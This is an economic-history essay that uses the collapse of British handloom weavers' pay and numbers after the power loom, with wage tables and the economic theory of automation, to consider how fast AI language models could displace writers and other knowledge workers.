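# How fast AI could displace writers and other knowledge workers: evidence from the decline of handloom weaving

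## Handloom weaving, the power loom and what displacement means

Handloom weavers made cloth on looms they worked by hand and foot, usually at home and for a merchant. In 1820 about 240,000 people in Britain wove cotton this way. By then factories had begun to install power looms, which ran on water or steam, and over the next few decades handloom weaving almost disappeared. Weavers' pay collapsed well before their numbers did.

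The episode has drawn new attention because of artificial intelligence (AI), above all language models, the programs that now draft, translate and summarise text. It may bear on how fast such programs could displace writers and other knowledge workers, meaning people who earn their living mainly by mental work such as analysis, translation or programming. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) use the weavers as a case where output per worker rose sharply but pay did not rise with it. Writers are easier to compare with weavers than most knowledge workers are, because many freelancers are paid by the word or the article, as weavers were paid by the length of cloth, and many work at home, as weavers did. Both groups have also had to compete with a machine that makes a similar product more cheaply.

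Unlike handloom weavers, writers can use the new technology at home. A weaver could not fit a steam engine into a cottage, so working with a power loom meant giving up working at home. In *The end of the working writer*, one observer's account, the newsletter author tedthoughts describes commercial writers in 2026 who let a language model produce most of a text and then edit it down.

### How cloth was made around 1800

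Making cotton cloth takes two main steps. Spinners draw out and twist raw fibre into yarn. Weavers then stretch one set of threads, the warp, lengthwise on a loom and pass another thread, the weft, back and forth across it with a shuttle. In 1770 both steps happened in the same cottages. Radcliffe, a weaver's son who had become a manufacturer, recalled in *On Power Looms* (1828) that men wove while women and children carded the cotton (combed its fibres straight) and spun it. He reckoned it took six to eight people to prepare and spin enough yarn for one weaver. A father might earn 8 to 10½ shillings a week at his loom and each son beside him 6 to 8, while carding and spinning paid one to three shillings to anyone from seven to eighty who could still see and move their hands.

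Some weavers bought their own yarn and sold the finished cloth at market. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, traced how most came instead to depend on a merchant, partly because preparing warps now required a warping mill, which took up too much room in a cottage and was idle too often to justify its cost there. Under this "putting-out" system, the economic historian Joyce Burnette writes, workers took materials from a merchant, worked at home and returned the product for a piece-rate wage, meaning pay per unit of output rather than per hour. Some weavers also farmed a few acres, some worked another man's loom for about two-thirds of the price, and some worked handlooms in a manufacturer's shed. But government Commissioners investigating the trade reported in 1841 that most weavers belonged to neither of the last two groups.

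Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, reconstructs a weaver's income as what remained of the price of the cloth after everyone else had taken a share:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

For a standard printing cloth, Allen assumes that a good weaver sent the shuttle across 100 times a minute, but for only 65 per cent of a 47½-hour week, because setting up and mending broken threads took the rest. That yields about 61 yards a week, or slightly more than two pieces. Guest, in *The Steam Loom* (1823), wrote that a very good hand weaver could make two shorter pieces of a denser cloth, which required almost the same number of passes of the shuttle. The formula is an accounting identity and does not explain who set the piece rate, but it does show how exposed the weavers were to falling cloth prices.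 Unless the cost of yarn or the manufacturer's share also fell, a fall in the price of cloth reduced their pay by the same amount.

### The prosperous years

The trade grew large because spinning changed first. Until the 1770s cotton yarn was generally too weak to serve as warp, so Lancashire weavers crossed it with linen. Bythell (1969), in *The labour force*, credits Richard Arkwright's water-frame, a spinning machine, with making all-cotton cloth possible, and notes that English law had banned such cloth until 1774. Spinning also came to need far less labour. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Acemoglu and Johnson give 2,000 hours after Samuel Crompton introduced his spinning "mule" in about 1780, and 300 by about 1795.

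Weaving was now the bottleneck, and nobody had a machine for it. Raw cotton imports more than quadrupled between 1781 and 1791. In Radcliffe's district, people knocked windows into barns and cart-houses to make room for looms, and a prosperous employer recalled decades later that whole households together earned between 40 and 120 shillings a week. But Chapman quotes an Oldham diarist who wrote in 1793 that weavers of fustian, a heavy, coarse cloth, could hardly earn the necessities of life.

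Historians date the "golden age" differently. Acemoglu and Johnson put it at about 1780 to 1800, and Radcliffe at 1788 to 1803. Allen finds that weavers earned about the same as building labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s, then earned more for about twenty years. The later fall in weavers' earnings looks much steeper when measured from the peak than from 1790.

In Allen's account, weavers' high earnings also helped bring about the power loom. A machine that replaces weavers saves its owner more when weavers are expensive, so even a slow, unreliable loom could cover its costs. Inventors therefore had to pay for less development before they had a loom they could sell.

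Many hand spinners who lost their work to spinning machines had moved into weaving. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* (2025) points out that the weavers had no similar trade to enter when power looms displaced them. Economists would say the weavers lacked a good "outside option", the term for the best work a person could realistically get after leaving their current occupation.

### The power loom from the 1780s to the 1850s

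Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who had never seen anyone weave when he took up the idea, patented a power loom in 1785. By his own account, which Guest reprinted, two strong men could work it only slowly and for a short time. Cartwright put about £30,000 into the project and never built a profitable loom.

One obstacle to power weaving was that weavers had to stop the early looms to dress the warp, a short stretch at a time, with flour paste that strengthened the threads. Thomas Johnson's dressing machine of 1803 treated the whole warp beforehand. In the same year, William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first power loom to succeed commercially. It averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, including stoppages, against 65 for a good hand weaver. Allen argues that it could still compete because factory owners ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women for less than hand weavers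 earned, and because the dressing machine let one weaver with an assistant mind two looms.

Progress after that was steady. The speeds below come from Allen, and the counts of looms in the United Kingdom come from Chapman.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1785–87 | Cartwright patents his looms; none pays |
| 1803 | Horrocks's loom (35 passes a minute) and Johnson's dressing machine |
| 1813 | 2,400 power looms at work |
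| 1820 | About 14,000 looms; the best now match a good hand weaver at about 65 passes |
| 1822 | Richard Roberts patents improvements that raise the speed to about 76 |
| 1829 | 55,500 looms |
| 1833 | 100,000 looms |
| 1836 | Speeds reach about 100 |
| 1842 | William Kenworthy and James Bullough's improvements bring about 130 |
| 1860 | About 200 passes; power looms can by now weave nearly every kind of Lancashire cotton |

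Guest estimated that by 1823 a boy or girl of fourteen or fifteen with two steam looms could weave three and a half times as much as the best hand weaver. But Chapman quotes John Kennedy, who in 1819 still thought it "problematical" whether the saving in labour made up for the expense of power and machinery.

### Four dates behind "how fast"

Displacement means losing pay, hours or employment because a machine now does work that people used to be paid to do. By this definition, a machine can displace a weaver by halving their earnings, even if they never leave the loom. "How fast" can therefore refer to at least four dates, which were decades apart for the weavers.

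A machine could weave crude cotton cloth in 1785, and doing so became barely profitable in 1803, but only for plain cloth. Power looms were just beginning to produce the finest muslins in the 1830s, and patterned cloth took longer. A forecast of when AI will be able to write a competent news report or legal summary is comparable only to the first of these dates, 1785.

Employers were slow to adopt the power loom. Nearly thirty years after Cartwright's first patent, the whole country had only 2,400 of them, and most of the growth came after 1820. Chapman attributes the delay to the usual troubles of new machinery: the looms broke down, they needed companion inventions such as the dressing machine, and the best workers avoided them. Cheap labour also slowed adoption. According to Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, hand weavers of low-grade cloth came to accept such low pay that a manufacturer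 saved almost nothing by replacing them.

Pay fell before most of this had happened. In the figures Acemoglu and Johnson use, a handloom weaver's weekly earnings dropped from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and the real wage, which is pay adjusted for changes in prices, more than halved. They link the collapse to the spread of the power loom, but the timing fits badly before 1815 and only roughly after it. Guest's figures imply that one power loom of 1823 did the work of between four and five ordinary handlooms. At that rate, which overstates what the older machines could do, the power looms of 1813 could have replaced about 10,500 handlooms, or 5 per cent of the trade, when some 212,000 people wove by hand. Cunningham likewise refused to blame machinery for the weavers' distress around their great strike of 1813, since the power loom was "still in its infancy". The same calculation for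 1820 gives about a quarter of the trade, enough to push down piece rates.

The number of handloom weavers was the last thing to fall. There were still between 200,000 and 250,000 of them in the early 1830s, although by Guest's ratio the 100,000 power looms of 1833 could have done the work of more than 400,000 handlooms. Cheaper cloth had attracted many more buyers. Accounts differ on when the trade ended. Bythell writes that cotton hand weavers had effectively disappeared by the late 1840s, while Chapman found that hand weaving continued to an appreciable extent, in some places and for some goods, well into the second half of the century.

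### How skilled the weavers were

Accounts of the weavers' skill conflict. Acemoglu and Johnson first call them skilled artisans, but later say the trade was easy to learn and did not require great expertise. In the *Wages* chapter of his history, Bythell counts weaving among the "relatively unskilled" trades, while Allen attributes the high earnings of the golden age to a scarce skill. These views can be reconciled, because even a simple skill is scarce when demand for it jumps. It stays scarce only until enough newcomers have learned it, which did not take long with plain weaving.

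Weavers' pay and their exposure to competition from power looms depended heavily on the cloth they wove. The Commissioners who studied the weavers in 1839 sorted their work into four classes: work that needed neither strength nor skill, only skill, only strength, and either both or unusual skill. Chapman reports that weavers in the top class earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, when the worst-paid weavers sometimes made 5 or 6. Patterned cloth required a harness loom, on which an assistant, often a child, raised chosen groups of warp threads to form the design. In southern Scotland, more than a fifth of the 51,000 hand weavers worked on such looms in 1839, and power looms did not compete with them for a long time. Cunningham records that as late as 1840 some people doubted that machines would ever suit fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion.

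This limits the comparison with writers. Plain weaving resembles knowledge work that a newcomer can learn in a few weeks, such as writing routine product descriptions. Specialist translators and investigative reporters are more like harness weavers, so the collapse of plain weavers' pay is weak evidence about what those translators and reporters will earn. But harness weavers eventually lost their protection too, once machines could follow a pattern.

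## Economic theory: when a machine lowers pay, jobs or neither

In 1819 David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his main book to explain why he no longer thought so. Handloom weavers' pay had been falling since at least 1806, and historians disagree about whether the weavers' distress changed his mind.

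### Ricardo's change of mind

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo recalled that he used to think a labour-saving machine made goods cheaper for everyone. He had reasoned that an employer who needed fewer workers would still have the same capital, and would use it to hire the displaced workers to make something else.

The new chapter, "On Machinery", is built around an example. A capitalist who produces food and other necessities has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which leaves him £2,000 to live on after wages. One year he has half of the workers build a machine.

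| | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Goods produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year he owns a machine worth £7,500 but has only £7,500 of goods. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he can afford less than half of his old wage bill. His profit has not changed, so the workers' loss gives him no reason to stop.

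The workers lose because the capitalist moved labour from making food to making a machine without saving anything extra to pay for it. Meacci (2008), in *The Machinery Question*, points out that the result would be the same if the new machine were identical to those already in use. He concludes that Ricardo's chapter is not about machines replacing people, and that Ricardo had no need to recant, because his earlier opinion concerned machines that already existed. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstruct the example and show that it works under strict assumptions, such as that the machine is suited only to land that is better than the worst land in use. They argue that these assumptions isolate the effect and don't mean that it is rare.

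Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He wrote that inventions usually arrive gradually and absorb newly saved capital. He also argued that a country that rejected them would drive its capital abroad, and that this capital would then employ nobody at home.

Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, then entered Parliament and sat on a committee on poor relief when weavers' protests were at their height. But the letters cited in Liberty Fund's *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy* date the change to after the protests. In 1820 Ricardo was still assuring a fellow economist, J. R. McCulloch, that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour", and he apparently still believed this in late November. By March 1821 Thomas Malthus knew that he had changed his view.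 In between, Ricardo had been writing notes on a book by Malthus, in which he asked whether replacing men with horses would hurt the working classes. A diarist named Mallet also took some credit, for an objection he had raised at Ricardo's dinner table. The weavers' distress may have made Ricardo more open to changing his view, but the surviving evidence points more directly to arguments with other economists.

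The weavers lost because the looms competed with them. Ricardo's example does not explain this, because in it the employer pays for the machine by cutting spending on wages. A mill owner who bought looms out of new savings would not have had to do that.

### How a machine changes the demand for labour

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo deal with this competition directly in their "task model". They treat production as a set of tasks, such as throwing a shuttle or mending a broken thread, each of which goes to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. In the version used by Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, a worker completes one unit of a task for a wage *w*, while one dollar of capital completes *a* units. The machine's cost per unit is therefore 1/*a*, and the employer automates the task when

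1/*a* < *w*

Each task that a machine takes over removes some demand for labour. But cheaper production also lets the firm sell more, so it may hire more people for the tasks it has not automated. Lower prices also leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere. Both effects depend on how much cheaper the machine is. A machine that costs 2 per cent less than a worker can take over the whole task and barely lower the price. Demand for labour can also recover through new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before the technology arrived.

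Both outcomes occurred in the cotton trade. Machine spinning had created jobs in weaving. When machines took over weaving too, Acemoglu and Johnson argue, little made up for the loss, because machines already did much of the spinning and clothing was too small a part of household spending for cheaper cloth to free much money for other things. New tasks became important only with the railways of the 1830s and widespread only after about 1850.

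Autor, Chin and colleagues find that new work also creates new kinds of expertise, which earn a premium (*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, 2026). But the new work seldom goes to the people who lost the old work. Autor and Thompson observe that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became computer programmers (*Beyond Job Displacement*, 2026).

Pay doesn't necessarily rise when output per worker does. It depends on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Suppose ten hand weavers have a loom each, and each makes two pieces of cloth a week. An eleventh weaver with a loom adds two more, so the average and marginal products are the same. Now suppose ten people mind twenty power looms and together make 140 pieces a week. Output per worker has risen to 14 pieces, but an eleventh person, with no loom to mind, can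 only fetch yarn and help with broken threads, and might add one piece. The owner will not pay that person more than the value of one piece.

If the owner can keep buying looms at the same cost, the eleventh person also gets two looms and the gap closes. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that the average and marginal products move together under such conditions. Even then, only people who mind power looms gain, and an hour at a handloom is still worth less than before.

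### A ceiling on hand workers' pay

How much less it is worth follows from the rule for automating a task. Suppose a merchant supplies the yarn and can have it woven either by a factory or by a hand weaver, with equally good results. The merchant will not pay the hand weaver more than the factory charges. If factories compete with one another, their charge falls to about what the weaving costs them, including an ordinary profit. So for the hand weaver:

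highest weekly pay = machine's cost per piece × pieces the hand weaver makes in a week

The labour part of that cost can be estimated from factory wages and output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson give an average wage of 124 pence a week for cotton factory workers in 1820. They also cite the historian David Landes, who wrote that by the mid-1820s one boy on two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a cottage weaver. If a factory worker earns 124 pence and makes as much as fifteen hand weavers, the factory spends 124 ÷ 15, or about 8 pence, on labour to make what one hand weaver makes in a week.

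The true ceiling was a good deal higher, because factories also had to pay for looms, engines, coal, buildings, overseers and the dressing of the warp. Landes's ratio is also a maximum. Guest's estimate for 1823, three and a half times the output of the best hand weaver, would give about 35 pence of labour. But a boy probably earned less than the average factory wage, which would lower the ceiling. The ceiling takes full effect only when factories can supply every buyer. Until then, the price has to stay high enough to keep some hand weavers at work, which helps to explain how they could still average 75 pence a week in 1830.

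The same rule explains why the weavers' low pay slowed the spread of the power loom and protected their work for a time. Ricardo wrote that machinery and labour are "in constant competition" and that employers often cannot use a machine profitably until wages rise.

Suppose a writer who earns $40 an hour takes five hours to write an article unaided, and so charges $200. A client could instead spend $1 on a language model and pay an editor $40 for an hour of checking and rewriting. If the client considers the two articles equally good, the unaided writer can now charge at most $41, or $8.20 an hour.

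In this example the price of the AI hardly matters. If it were free, the ceiling would fall by only 20 cents an hour. The editor's time matters far more:

| Editor's time per article | Highest price | Unaided writer's highest hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $121 | $24.20 |
| 1 hour | $41 | $8.20 |
| 15 minutes | $11 | $2.20 |

The ceiling on pay for unaided writing also depends on the editor's rate. If displaced writers compete for editing work and push its rate down to $20 an hour, the ceiling drops to $4.20 an hour. Clients who prefer an unaided article will pay more. At the original editing rate, a client who values it at $60 extra will pay up to $101, or $20.20 an hour. The ceiling therefore puts the most pressure on pay for writing whose buyers do not care who wrote it.

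### When cheaper output creates more jobs

The writer in this example can also become the editor. The pay is still $40 an hour, but each article now needs one hour of work instead of five, so clients must buy five times as many articles to keep the same number of people busy.

Whether a machine reduces employment in a trade depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Ricardo described an unfavourable case in the stocking trade. If the same workers could make four times as many stockings but buyers wanted only twice as many, half of the workers would have to leave. If the price fell by three-quarters, the elasticity of demand in this example would be one half.

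For the article whose price falls from $200 to $41, and assuming that the elasticity is the same at every price, the results are:

| Demand elasticity | Articles sold, compared with before | Hours of human work, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 44% |
| 1 | 4.9 times | 98% |
| 1.5 | 10.8 times | 215% |

Total hours of work grow only if the elasticity of demand is at least slightly above one. This elasticity probably differs a lot between kinds of writing. People have limited time to read news, but an online shop might commission descriptions for thousands of products that previously had none.

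Demand for cotton grew as it became cheaper. Britain's raw cotton imports rose from about 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning factories employed 60,000 people in 1788 and 115,000 in 1820, even though the labour needed to spin a pound of cotton had fallen by well over two-thirds. Not all of this growth was a response to price, since population and export markets also grew. The employment figures also leave out people who had spun at home and lost the work.

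More sales create jobs only if the machine leaves work for people to do. American power looms left quite a lot, according to *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008). The looms raised and lowered the warp threads, threw the shuttle, beat the weft into place and wound on the finished cloth. Weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, repair broken threads and free stuck shuttles, and no widely used loom changed its own bobbins until the end of the nineteenth century. By 1902 a weaver tended seven or eight looms and produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a hand weaver in 1802. Total weaving hours could therefore grow only if cloth sales rose by more than output per hour.

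Bessen's model also shows why the remaining work can become more valuable. For example, suppose a loom can weave four yards an hour but stands idle for a quarter of the time while the weaver deals with stoppages. Each yard takes 15 minutes of running and 5 minutes of stoppage, so the loom produces three yards an hour. A weaver who halves the stoppage time raises that to 3.4. If the loom's speed doubles, running time falls to 7.5 minutes a yard, but the stoppages still take 5 minutes because each yard uses the same length of yarn and needs as many new bobbins. The loom then makes 4.8 yards an hour, and halving the stoppage time raises that to 6. The same skill adds almost three times as much cloth per hour as on the slower loom.

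New weavers sometimes kept their looms running only 20 per cent of the time. Bessen attributes much of the saving in labour over the century to what weavers learned on the job, and less to the inventions themselves. An editor who can quickly find the errors in AI drafts might gain in the same way, as long as the AI cannot find those errors itself. None of this helped people who stayed at handlooms, since factories could meet the extra demand without them.

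### Which tasks the machine takes

Automation can also change who is able to do a job. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations in which computers took over much of the routine work.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

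Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and were left with problems that needed training to solve. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could do it earned more. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their work, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking shelves. More people could now do the job, so employment rose while pay fell. Both pay changes are adjusted for inflation.

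In the model behind this, a worker must be able to do every task in the job that a machine does not. Automating the hardest task therefore opens the job to people who couldn't do that task, while automating an easy one makes the hard tasks a larger part of the job. To test the model, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise required in each of 303 occupations by how rare and specialised the words in its task descriptions were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 per cent.

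Autor and Thompson's explanation for the falling number of accounting clerks is less secure. Their model uses a demand elasticity above one, so higher productivity alone does not reduce employment. They concede that businesses may have wanted only a limited amount of bookkeeping, in which case the number of clerks would have fallen even with plenty of qualified applicants.

The power loom took over the central task of hand weaving and opened the trade to people whom mill owners could pay less. Software did much the same to the work of inventory clerks. AI could raise or lower writers' pay. Autor and Thompson use the example of proofreading, which is expert work for an editorial assistant but a minor chore for a professor. Software that proofreads well makes the assistant easier to replace and gives the professor more time for research. Likewise, the $40 rate for editing AI drafts would hold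 up if the job required an experienced reporter's judgement, but would probably fall if any careful reader could do it.

### When machines take the alternatives too

Workers whose pay falls can limit their losses if they have a good outside option. Suppose a writer's pay falls from $40 an hour to $20, and the best alternative is a marketing job at $36. The writer recovers $16 of the $20 loss by moving. If AI has also cut marketing pay to $22, the writer recovers only $2.

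Fan estimates how much this matters across the American labour market. He mapped 862 occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they require, on the principle that people move more easily between jobs that need similar skills. He then used GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, to classify about 19,200 tasks by whether AI could perform them. Roughly a third were classified as tasks AI could perform, and they were concentrated in jobs that depend on cognitive skills, which are the jobs knowledge workers would find it easiest to move between.

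Fan calculates that, because the affected jobs require such similar skills, about 40 per cent of the relative change in demand for different occupations becomes a change in their relative pay. Workers recover only about a fifth of their lost wages by switching occupations. The concentration of automation in jobs with similar skills makes workers a third less mobile than they would be if the same amount of automation were spread evenly across skills.

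These estimates depend on a fixed list of occupations, so they leave out any new ones that AI might create. They are too pessimistic if new work arrives quickly and displaced people can do it. But GPT-4o was much weaker than the models of late 2026, and a current model would probably put more tasks within AI's reach.

Fan also modelled the effect of speed, using a version of the model in which workers face costs when they switch jobs. With gradual automation, movement between occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the shift in demand and made up for about half of the lost wages. He then assumed that AI would spread rapidly, matching the scale of earlier automation by 2030. In that case, movement absorbed less than a third of the shift at first, and workers recovered only about a third of their losses.

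## Wage and employment figures for handloom weavers, 1788 to 1862

Handloom weavers' average pay fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, while the number of weavers rose by 30 per cent. The number of weavers did not start to fall until the early 1830s, and about 3,000 people still wove cotton by hand in 1862.

The pay and employment figures below are estimates for the British cotton industry that the statistician George Wood published in 1910, as reproduced by Acemoglu and Johnson. The power loom counts come from Acemoglu and Johnson and from Chapman's *Lancashire Cotton Industry*. Pay is in pence a week (12 pence made a shilling), and the factory columns include spinners as well as weavers.

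| Year | Hand weaver's pay | Factory worker's pay | Handloom weavers | Factory workers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | – | – | 108,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 1801 | – | – | 164,000 | 83,000 | – |
| 1806 | 240 | 121 | 184,000 | 90,000 | – |
| 1813 | – | – | 212,000 | 107,000 | 2,400 |
| 1817 | – | – | 228,000 | 121,000 | – |
| 1820 | 99 | 124 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 14,150 |
| 1825 | – | – | 240,000 | 173,000 | – |
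| 1829 | – | – | – | – | 55,500 |
| 1830 | 75 | – | – | – | – |
| 1831 | – | – | 240,000 | 187,000 | – |
| 1833 | – | – | 213,000 | 208,000 | 100,000 |
| 1835 | – | – | 188,000 | 220,000 | 116,801 |
| 1839 | – | – | 135,000 | 259,000 | – |
| 1847 | – | – | 53,000 | 277,000 | – |
| 1850 | – | – | 40,000 | 331,000 | – |
| 1856 | – | – | 23,000 | 379,000 | – |
| 1862 | – | – | 3,000 | 452,000 | – |

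By 1870 the industry had more than 440,000 power looms. Hand weavers' pay never recovered. Allen finds that building labourers in Lancashire earned about the same as hand weavers in 1770, but three to four times as much by the mid-nineteenth century.

Hand weavers' pay fell fastest just after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that hand weavers and factory workers earned a combined average of 150 pence a week that year. If factory pay was about 120 pence, hand weavers must have averaged about 165. On that estimate, their pay fell by about 4 per cent a year from 1806 to 1815, almost 10 per cent a year from 1815 to 1820, and less than 3 per cent a year in the 1820s.

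Pay had therefore halved by 1820 at the latest, but the number of weavers did not halve until about 1840. Once weavers began to leave, their numbers fell quickly. Wood last puts the number at 240,000 in 1831, and nearly four-fifths of them had gone by 1847.

### How reliable the figures are

Nobody counted the weavers every year. Wood gives exactly 240,000 for 1820, 1823, 1824, 1825 and 1831, so he was almost certainly carrying one estimate forward. Other sources show the number still rising, to 250,000 in 1834, when Wood's figure had already fallen to about 200,000. The date when weavers began to leave the trade is therefore uncertain by a few years. Bythell distrusted the early data but thought 200,000 to 250,000 would not overstate the peak. Perhaps another 50,000 people helped the weavers without weaving themselves. Much larger numbers circulated at the time. According to Hansard, the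 record of parliamentary debates, Lord Dudley Stuart told the Commons in 1835 that 800,000 people lived by weaving, a figure that probably included weavers of wool, silk and linen.

Wood's estimate of the number of weavers in factories jumps from 15,000 in 1823 to 45,000 in 1824. This seems more likely to reflect a change of source than a burst of hiring, although Edward Baines, who wrote a history of the industry in 1835, thought mills added power looms fastest in 1824 and 1825.

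The pay figures have a more basic problem, which is that merchants paid by the piece, so a weaver's earnings depended on the cloth, the town and how hard that person worked. Bythell warned in *Wages* that it is very difficult to turn piece rates into earnings. Wood's averages also covered a wide range of local pay. *Working-class “Progress” in Lancashire*, a hostile review of Wood's book by the socialist John A. Dawson, quoted some of his local figures for 1806, which were 21 to 22 shillings a week in Bolton and 17s 8d to 32s 6d in Glasgow. Wood himself was uneasy about the overall result. He wrote that it would take "very sound evidence" to establish both that cotton workers as a whole earned as much in 1806 as in 1890 and that their pay had fallen by over half within 25 years.

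Allen calculated handloom weavers' earnings from cloth prices, and his results broadly match what people reported at the time. But his figures are for a good weaver in full-time work, who earned more than the average.

The weekly figures probably also understate how much the weavers lost because they leave out the cost of working at home. Johnstone (1976), in *The Standard of Living of Worsted Workers in Keighley*, argues that studies of living standards should use earnings, preferably after deductions, rather than wage rates. In 1814, a weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week and spent 5s 3d of it on loom repairs, rent and similar costs. By 1833, a family of that size could earn 12 shillings and still spent 4s 3d on these costs. Gross earnings had fallen by 77 per cent, but the amount left for food, clothing and everything else had fallen by 83 per cent.

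The weekly figures also don't account for changes in hours. By the usual account, weavers worked about four days a week in the golden age, and 14 to 16 hours a day for six days a week by the 1830s. If they worked 47½ hours a week in 1806, the figure Allen uses for a full-time weaver, and 84 hours in 1830, their hourly pay would have fallen by 82 per cent, from about 5 pence to less than a penny, while weekly pay fell by 69 per cent.

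Much of the evidence on the 1830s came from weavers who were asking Parliament for help and so had reason to exaggerate their hardship. But Acemoglu and Johnson point out that people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline. Chapman notes that the Commissioners who investigated the trade after 1839 were more sceptical than the earlier committees but still confirmed the main claims about poverty.

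### What a week's pay could buy

In 1835 a parliamentary committee published a measure of the weavers' standard of living based on how much food a week's pay would buy. Between 1797 and 1804, when weekly pay was 26s 8d, it would buy 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes, or 55 of meat, an average of 281 pounds. For 1818 to 1825, when pay was 8s 9d, Acemoglu and Johnson give an average of 103 pounds and Chapman gives 108. By 1832 to 1834 the average had fallen to 83 pounds.

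Averaging the four amounts is the same as assuming that the family spent a quarter of its pay on each food. Because potatoes were cheap, they make up almost three-quarters of the 281 pounds, so the measure mostly tracks their price. Other foods give a smaller fall. Schulze-Gaevernitz, in *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*, lists flour and oatmeal separately for weavers in Bolton. A week's pay bought 100 pounds of flour in 1797 to 1804 and 48 pounds in 1818 to 1825, a fall of 52 per cent, while the average for the four foods fell by more than 60 per cent.

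The measure was also easy to misuse. John Maxwell, the MP who brought the weavers' case to the Commons in July 1835, said that a weaver's pay in 1797 had bought 281 pounds of flour "besides all the other necessaries of life". The whole of that pay would have bought about 100 pounds of flour.

Economists now prefer a price index that weights each item by its share of a typical family's spending. Allen and Gregory Clark have each produced one for this period. Acemoglu and Johnson tried both on Wood's series and found that weavers' real wages fell steeply by 1820 with either. The choice of index matters little because money wages fell so far that prices would have had to fall by more than half to make up for it. On Allen's index, prices were about 10 per cent higher in the early to mid-1820s than in the early 1800s.

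The choice of price index matters much more for workers in general. Estimates of money wages across the whole economy are similar, but the price indices diverge after 1815. Real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851 on Clark's figures and by 25 per cent on Allen's. Much of the dispute is about the price of bread, which Clark inferred from the price of wheat because he believed that the quality of loaves had declined. Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf of legally defined quality, and argued that bread had become cheaper relative to wheat for other reasons, such as better milling.

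Acemoglu and Johnson find Allen's case more convincing. Allen's index shows real wages across the economy barely rising until the mid to late 1820s, while Clark's shows them starting to rise in the 1810s. Economic historians largely agree that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. So for at least the first decade of the weavers' decline, and perhaps the first two, workers elsewhere were not visibly gaining from the new machinery either. Within the cotton mills, real wages fell by about 10 per cent between 1806 and 1820, because money pay hardly changed while prices rose.

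Average wages for the whole cotton industry can mislead after 1830, because they could rise without anybody getting a raise. If factory workers had always earned 124 pence a week and hand weavers 75, the industry's average would still have risen from 96 pence in 1831 to 119 in 1850, because most of the hand weavers had gone. Brown (1990) finds that, with handloom workers included, living standards in the industry improved only in the 1840s. He also estimates that up to a quarter of factory workers' gains by 1850 only compensated them for the high rents and poor sanitation of the towns.

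### Why pay fell before power looms were common

The 1835 committee blamed the weavers' distress on machinery, wartime taxes, currency changes that made those taxes heavier, yarn exports, and competition among employers who made low profits. Historians have debated much the same causes ever since.

Power looms cannot account for the early part of the fall. Parliament received average prices for weaving in 1808, which had dropped from £5 in September 1802 to £2 5s in March 1808. At that time almost all cotton weavers in Britain still used handlooms. Chapman thought that competition from power looms did not become very serious until 1812 at the earliest, and considerably later in many places.

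Bolton's weavers specialised in finer cloth, for which power looms were of little use. As late as 1834 the town had 7,000 to 8,000 hand weavers and only 1,466 power looms. Yet the hand weavers' pay had fallen by about three-quarters, from 26s 8d a week in 1797–1804 to 6s 4d in 1825–1832. Power looms may have hurt them indirectly in the 1820s, if people who could no longer live by weaving plain cloth switched to finer cloth. But Bolton pay had already fallen to 20s a week in 1804–1811, before there were enough power looms to displace anybody.

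Chapman rejected taxes, bad harvests and the fall in prices after the war as a sufficient explanation for the fall in weavers' pay, because they affected everyone. Clark's wage series support him. Between the 1810s and the 1820s, the average daily pay of builders' helpers fell by 9 per cent and that of farm workers by 4 per cent, so something specific to weaving must explain the rest of the fall in weavers' pay.

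One possible reason weavers' pay fell is that the trade was easy to enter. Bythell writes that a newcomer needed very little money to start, and the number of hand weavers grew by 70 per cent between 1788 and 1806. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Cunningham quotes a contemporary who thought that high pay had led to the collapse by attracting labourers who were used to earning much less and would weave for lower rates. In this account, their arrival began a "train of disasters".

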